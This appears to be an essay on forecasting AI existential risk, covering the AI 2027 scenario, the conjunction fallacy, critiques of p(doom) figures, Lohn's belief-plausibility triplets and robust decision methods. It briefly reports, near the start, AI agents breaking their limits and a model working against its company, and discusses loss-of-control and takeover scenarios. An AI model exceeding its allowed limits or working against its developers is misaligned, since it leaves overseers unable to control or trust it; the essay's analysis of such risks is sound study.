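The grade is some evidence about the timetable but almost none about which ending is more likely. The endings share everything that happens before late 2027, so a reader should expect the same test scores and revenues on the way to either one, and observing them gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between the endings. In 2020, recorded emissions matched RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway, but that match had the same limitation because the pathways had barely diverged by then.

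The early results can still change a p(doom) by changing *q*. A reader who accepts the panel's 2% and 10% and starts with *q* at 20% has a p(doom) of 3.6%. If she thinks the progress of 2025 and 2026 was three times as likely in a world heading for rapid progress as in one that was not, her *q* rises to about 43% and her p(doom) to 5.4%, even though her estimates of how dangerous each world would be stay the same.

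Evidence about the choice between the endings would have to come from how companies behave when they find a model working against them. OpenAI's decision to suspend training after its agents broke their limits in 2026 is therefore more relevant than any test score. The decision looks a little like the slowdown ending, but a pause by a company that believes it has time is weak evidence of what it would do if a rival were only months behind.

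A detailed story also needs one date, even if its writers consider many dates possible. By late 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI had moved from about 2027 to about 2030, according to the RAND review. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the *AI 2027* team reported slightly shorter timelines again. The scenario's title still contains a single year, which readers may mistake for the team's forecast.

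### What vivid stories do to judgment

Extra detail can only make a story less probable, because every added event also has to happen. Yet people often judge the more detailed story more probable, as Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events together.

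The second event can't be more likely than the first, which includes it. But the invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Later experiments found that people make it less often when they answer with counts, such as "how many out of 100", so the wording accounts for part of the effect. The AI Impacts survey produced the same pattern with its narrower question about loss of control. A scenario such as *AI 2027* gives reasons for hundreds of events, and readers may finish it believing its ending is more likely than they considered "AI kills everyone" to be before they started.

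Dividing an outcome into parts can also inflate its estimated probability. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students how likely a randomly chosen death was to be from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%. Seeing the parts named had reminded them of possibilities that the general label didn't bring to mind.

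Philip Tetlock found that detailed scenarios can inflate even experts' probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked specialists to consider the future of Canada, including whether Quebec would secede. After working through detailed ways in which the country might break up or hold together, they raised their probabilities for both outcomes until the total exceeded 100%. The effect was strongest among open-minded specialists who drew on many ideas, because they could find some truth in nearly every story. These specialists were usually his better forecasters.

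If the probabilities total more than 100%, some of them are too high, but the total doesn't show which. Someone who gives doom a 10% chance, then gives five non-overlapping ways it could happen 4% each, now has 20% for the same outcome. Imagining the scenarios may have made her overestimate the risk, or she may have overlooked some real dangers before. She can check by describing the good, neutral and mildly bad futures in as much detail as the terrible ones and making all the probabilities add up to 100%. AI researchers gave lower odds to the worst outcomes when AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% among several futures, although that survey did not describe each future in detail.

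### What RAND found missing

The RAND review suggests using forecasts and scenarios together more closely. An official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether anything she does would change it. She would learn more from separate forecasts for each policy she could choose. Exercises in 2024 suggest that assumptions matter too, because players' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

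The review finds several gaps in the information that such forecasts would need. One person or team built each of the influential models of when AGI will arrive, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. One such model, Ajeya Cotra's from 2020, compares the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, so a modest change in this input can move the predicted date by decades. There are also no validated models of how technical ability changes the economy.

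Tests of AI ability also become less useful over time. On the 57-subject exam MMLU, the best score rose from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts, and the test soon could barely distinguish leading models. Models may also have seen the questions during training, so one could reach the score named in a scenario without having the ability that score was meant to indicate.

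The review's set of futures has a similar gap to LEAP's. It largely assumes that investment and technical improvement will continue. It acknowledges that AI could enter another long period of stagnation but doesn't develop that scenario. The review also calls for some caution because language models drafted most of the text, and the human researchers report that they had to correct references to papers that didn't exist.

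Officials trying to tell which scenario they are in would most like to know how much AI research is already done by AI. The review suggests treating a share above 50% as a reason to stop assuming slow progress. But it advises against tying automatic responses to such thresholds, since AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones without any dramatic change in policy. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when AI had crossed the 50% threshold, because the best evidence is in companies' internal records of whether people or AI wrote the code and ran the experiments, which the companies have commercial reasons to keep private.

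## Should policy rest on these numbers, or on another way of stating uncertainty?

A government that has to decide this year whether to restrict AI can't wait to learn which scenario is unfolding. It could ask forecasters for a probability of catastrophe and weigh that against the cost of acting. In July 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that it should not. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they accept forecasts of AI extinction as an academic exercise and as a possible help to companies, but object to governments relying on them. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

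1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: with a record of similar past cases, with a reliable theory, or with her own record of accurate forecasts.
2. For human extinction through AI, nobody has any of the three.
3. A government that restricts people's freedom at great cost owes them reasons they can examine.
4. So governments should not restrict AI on the strength of these probabilities.

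### What justifies a probability?

A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing different past cases might change the estimate by 20%, which is still accurate enough for the insurer's business. Sherlock Holmes bases his estimate on a theory instead of past cases. In one story, he works out that a thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and from that he calculates a two-in-three chance of catching him. Scientists can use both past cases and theory to estimate the risk from asteroids.

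People have proposed extinct animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. The closest thing to a theory compares AI's computing needs with the human brain's, and it doesn't address control either. Forecasters' track records also offer little guidance, since the 2022 tournament found almost no relation between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of long-run risk.

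Even a long record of similar events may not be enough to estimate the chance of the largest disasters, because a small change in the power law fitted to the record greatly changes the forecast. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal extends the trend in death tolls from over 13,000 recorded terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and gets a chance of extinction of about three in a billion over 50 years. But the recorded death tolls span only three orders of magnitude, and the calculation extends the trend by another seven.

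In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Molly Hickman (2024), a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends explicit probabilities and points out that many serious risks have no clear reference class. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecasters' combined probability was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The combined probability reached 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February.

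The forecasts in Hickman's example were useful, but Russia had seized Crimea in 2014 and was visibly massing troops, so the forecasters had a precedent and new evidence every week. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity to past cases is a matter of degree. AI extinction is much less like past events than the invasion of Ukraine was, and Hickman's example doesn't show that forecasts are still useful for events with so little precedent.

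Scott Alexander makes a more basic objection in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that too high because they know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. He is right that evidence can count even if it falls short of a reference class or a theory, but such evidence leaves room for widely different estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, a nearly fiftyfold range.

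### Reasons the public can examine

A government that acts on a forecast has to defend it to the people who lose out, because they can't ignore it the way they could ignore someone's odds on a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would take something valuable from people who may not believe in the danger.

Alexander compares quoting an expert's probability with saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Both statements direct the listener to reasons she can look up. But climatologists' papers contain measurements that opponents can check. Narayanan and Kapoor found mostly speculation in the reasons tournament participants gave, such as the idea that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster. They still praise the tournament for publishing those reasons and advise governments to ignore surveys that report only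 the totals.

The principle of public justification also applies when governments decide not to act. If a company builds a system that some of its own researchers think has a 10% chance of killing everyone, it imposes that risk on people who never agreed to it. Those people could reasonably ask for evidence that the risk is small. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political position, but it doesn't follow from the unreliability of the forecasts.

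In a comment on the essay, a reader made the related objection that uncertainty "cuts both ways". Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, though they left their reasons for a later essay. But that conclusion is itself a forecast about existential risk. They also remark that Lina Khan's 15% is about a thousand times higher than a figure they would call techno-optimist, so their threshold is apparently near 0.015%.

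At this point, Hickman asks for a numerical estimate of how much restrictions would increase the risk. She illustrates the value of numbers with two people, a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says that if it happened, he would raise his estimate of the risk from AI to one in a thousand.

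The sceptic's numbers are incoherent, though Hickman doesn't mention it. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already implies a present risk of at least

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, which is ten times his stated figure. To be consistent, he could raise his estimate to at most one in 10,000 after the attack. If he had said only that he would "become more concerned", nobody could have spotted the mistake. Explicit probabilities can therefore improve a debate even when nobody knows which of them are accurate.

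### A die with three unseen faces

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also wants numbers but thinks a single number isn't enough. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) distinguishes randomness from ignorance, using the example of a six-sided die. We have seen only three of its faces. One has a star, two are blank, and we don't know what is on the other three.

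| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly does the evidence support a star? (belief) | 1/6 | One face certainly has a star |
| How far does the evidence leave a star possible? (plausibility) | 4/6 | Only two faces certainly have none |
| How likely is a star? (probability) | 1/3 | One of the three visible faces has a star |

The probability of 1/3 rests on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. If each hidden face had a 50% chance of a star, the probability would be 2.5/6, or about 42%. Belief and plausibility don't depend on such an assumption, because the true chance of a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6 whatever is on the hidden faces.

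For AI, Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*), and ignorance (*I*). Belief in catastrophe is *C*, and its plausibility is *C* + *I*. The die is written [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone, leaving ignorance out:

*p* = *C* / (*C* + *N*)

Very different triplets can then have the same probability.

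| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.25/1 = 25% | 0.001/0.004 = 25% |
| Belief | 25% | 0.1% |
| Plausibility | 25% | 99.7% |

For a minister, the first triplet means that the experts know the chance of disaster, and that it is one in four. More research would not change that figure, so she may as well decide now whether the risk is acceptable. The second triplet means that the experts have almost no evidence either way. Research and monitoring could change their estimate enormously, so she has good reason to fund both and to avoid commitments she can't reverse.

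The same distinction might partly explain why, in the 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI, the sceptics put the risk at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, with the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively. They would then disagree only about how much evidence there is against catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups for such triplets, and Lohn thinks the reasons they gave suggest that their beliefs differed too. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

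Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to show how much a person knows. He gives a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads, and also to each of the two possible results of a process he knows nothing about. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind the number can ask. In practice this is close to Lohn's advice, but Alexander's rule of 50% for total ignorance conflicts with Lohn's formula. If the minister split the 99.6% ignorance in the second triplet evenly, she would get a probability of about 50% instead of 25%.

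Plausibility is also easy to misuse. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. On Lohn's scale, the same man could call the eruption almost 100% plausible, and he could say the same of almost any disaster he had never studied. Lohn thinks high plausibility figures for AI may motivate more aggressive policy. But a government that ranked dangers by plausibility would put the least-studied ones first, whether or not they were serious.

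### Combining two experts who disagree

Lohn's method also provides rules for combining experts. Suppose one gives catastrophe 15% and another 20%, each from independent evidence, and neither admits any ignorance. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. Multiplying them gives

Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
They conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

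Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives 0.03 to catastrophe, 0.68 to no catastrophe and 0.29 to ignorance. An analyst might also treat the experts' remaining 85% and 80% as ignorance rather than as belief that there will be no catastrophe. If the experts have read the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of their odds.

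| How the analyst treats the 15% and the 20% | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, no ignorance, Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Independent, no ignorance, Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |
| Independent, the rest is ignorance, either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Same evidence, no ignorance, logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's estimate, because it treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so 15% and 20% both count as evidence against catastrophe. But suppose both experts started at 1%, and each independently found evidence that raised their estimate, one to 15% and the other to 20%. Combining their evidence by Bayes' rule would give about 81%. The right answer depends on where the experts started, which we can't tell from their stated odds.

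The standard objection to Dempster's rule concerns sources that conflict almost completely. Lohn acknowledges that these rules can have "paradoxical outcomes" and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, who imagined two doctors examining the same patient in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). One doctor sees a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. The other sees a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a brain tumour certain, even though both doctors considered it very unlikely.

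Defenders of the rule reply that each doctor gave the other's main diagnosis a 0% chance, so only the tumour was left. That is logically correct, but people who say 0% rarely mean that something is impossible. If each doctor had given the other's main diagnosis 0.1%, the combined figure for the tumour would fall from 100% to about 5%. AI experts disagree almost as sharply as Zadeh's doctors, so a minister should be wary of any single figure such a rule produces.

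### Probability intervals

An interval is a simpler way to express ignorance. In de Finetti's betting definition, a person's probability for an event is the single price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays €1 if the event happens. If she may name two prices, the most she would pay for the ticket is her lower probability, and the least she would sell it for is her upper probability. For a star on Lohn's die, these are about 17 and 67 cents, and she would not trade at any price between them.

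With the die, the interval runs from belief to plausibility. Lohn warns that this may not hold when analysts combine conflicting sources. If two experts say 15% and 20%, the obvious range is 15–20%, but Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is outside it. A minister who hears "15–20%" also knows immediately that the experts disagree, and by how much.

Someone who gives a range of probabilities still has to justify both ends, which is as hard as justifying a single number. A range can also widen as people learn. Suppose a forecaster's range is 1–10% and she sees evidence that is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Her range becomes 2–18%. If she starts from total ignorance, with a range of 0–100%, no evidence of this kind can move either end, so she has to rule out part of the range before she can learn.

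### When does a dispute over the odds matter?

A range of risk estimates is enough to decide on a policy if the risk at which the policy becomes worth its cost lies outside that range. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost whenever the risk of catastrophe is above 0.5%. One adviser says the risk is 1% and another says 10%. Both should recommend the programme, so the minister doesn't need to decide who is right. But if the programme is worth its cost only when the risk is above 5%, the decision depends on which estimate the minister accepts.

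In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones shows where such a threshold could come from. He notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, even when he gives future generations no weight. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

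His figures can be turned into a rough threshold. One per cent of American GDP is about $850 per person, or $17,000 over 20 years if we ignore growth and interest. If the programme removes a share *e* of the risk, it breaks even at

risk = 17,000 / (10,000,000 × *e*) = 0.17% / *e*

A programme that removes a third of the risk is worth its cost if p(doom) is above about 0.5%, but one with the same budget that removes a thirtieth is worth it only above about 5%. The first is therefore worth funding whether p(doom) is 1% or 10%, while the second is worth funding only at 10%. The decision depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk as well as on p(doom).

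It is also hard to estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk. A second commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that climate policy has a fairly clear baseline, because companies have little reason of their own to cut emissions. AI companies already work on control because customers want products that follow instructions. So it is unclear what "no safety measures" would mean, or how much risk a government programme would remove beyond what companies would remove anyway.

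Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that these calculations resemble Pascal's wager. If extinction is unimaginably bad because it prevents all future lives, even a minute probability of it justifies any sacrifice. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley agree that democratic governments can't use an argument that demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, but they maintain that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. This answers the worry about Pascal's wager, but not the more practical worry that an unfounded estimate of even a 1% risk could justify drastic measures, because billions of existing lives are at stake.

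### Choosing without agreed odds

When the break-even point lies inside the range of estimates, a government can look for a different policy. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that methods which start from predictions often undermine trust and hinder good decisions. Robust decision making, which he helped develop at RAND, starts from the proposed policies. Analysts use a computer model to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of possible futures and find the conditions under which it fails. They then adjust the policies and test them again. A robust policy performs acceptably across the whole range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any particular one.

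In *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology* (2000), David Robalino and Lempert compared climate policies in 1,611 simulated futures. A carbon tax alone worked best if clean technology spread easily or climate change caused little damage. Otherwise, a tax combined with technology subsidies worked better. Where the combination was worse, the difference was small, so people could support it without agreeing on the odds.

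Wrongly allowing advanced AI and wrongly halting it have very unequal consequences. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes both errors in the case of a treaty to halt advanced AI. Humanity may go extinct if governments wrongly refuse to sign, whereas governments that wrongly halt lose AI's economic, scientific and medical benefits and may fall behind countries that ignore the treaty.

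The invented figures below compare three policies. A catastrophe costs 1,000 units. Safeguards cost 2 units and remove 30% of the risk, while a halt costs 40 and removes 90%. Each entry is the cost of the policy plus the expected cost of the remaining risk.

| Risk without new measures | No new measures | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.7 | 40.1 |
| 1% | 10 | 9 | 41 |
| 10% | 100 | 72 | 50 |
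| Largest regret | 50 | 22 | 39.1 |

Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one at the same level of risk. The largest regret for safeguards is 22, at a risk of 10%, where a halt would have been better. A minister who wants to keep her largest regret as small as possible would choose safeguards without having to decide whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

But she does have to decide where the range ends. If it extended to 20%, safeguards would have a regret of 82 there, and the halt would become the choice with the smallest maximum regret. Leaving 20% out of the table means judging it too unlikely to consider, much as planners judge likelihood when they choose scenarios.

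Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible". This is a stricter test than robustness. The safeguards in the table fail it because, at a risk of 0.1%, they cost slightly more than doing nothing. They would pass if they had other benefits worth at least 1.7 units, perhaps from preventing ordinary cyberattacks. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive national AI strategy, and some measures of that kind might pass the test. The first reader asked whether policies should also have to help if the risk is high. Safeguards that remove 30% of a 10% risk do help, but they leave a 7% chance of catastrophe.

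### Does every choice imply a probability?

A Bayesian would reply that choosing a policy implies a judgement about probability, whether or not anyone states it. In the example above, safeguards are better than no new measures when the risk is above 2/(0.3 × 1,000), or about 0.7%, and a halt is better than safeguards when it is above about 6.3%. If the minister accepts the costs in the table and chooses safeguards, she is acting as if the risk lies between these figures. She might as well state that range so that others can criticise it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), which draws on practice in nuclear power, aviation and three other industries, also concludes that scenarios without estimates can't support real trade-offs.

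The reply is strong, but a choice doesn't always reveal what someone thinks the risk is. The minister might reject a halt only because she thinks the state has no right to impose one. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* offers an alternative to calculation, in which people propose actions, criticize them, and choose the one that best survives the criticism. Many governments try to work this way. But opponents of an expensive measure will eventually object that the danger is too unlikely to justify it, and supporters can't answer them without at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is.

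A rough estimate may be enough. For the choice in the table, the minister needs to know only whether the risk is below 0.7%, between 0.7% and 6.3%, or above 6.3%. She would choose the same policy at 1% as at 5%, but different policies at the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.
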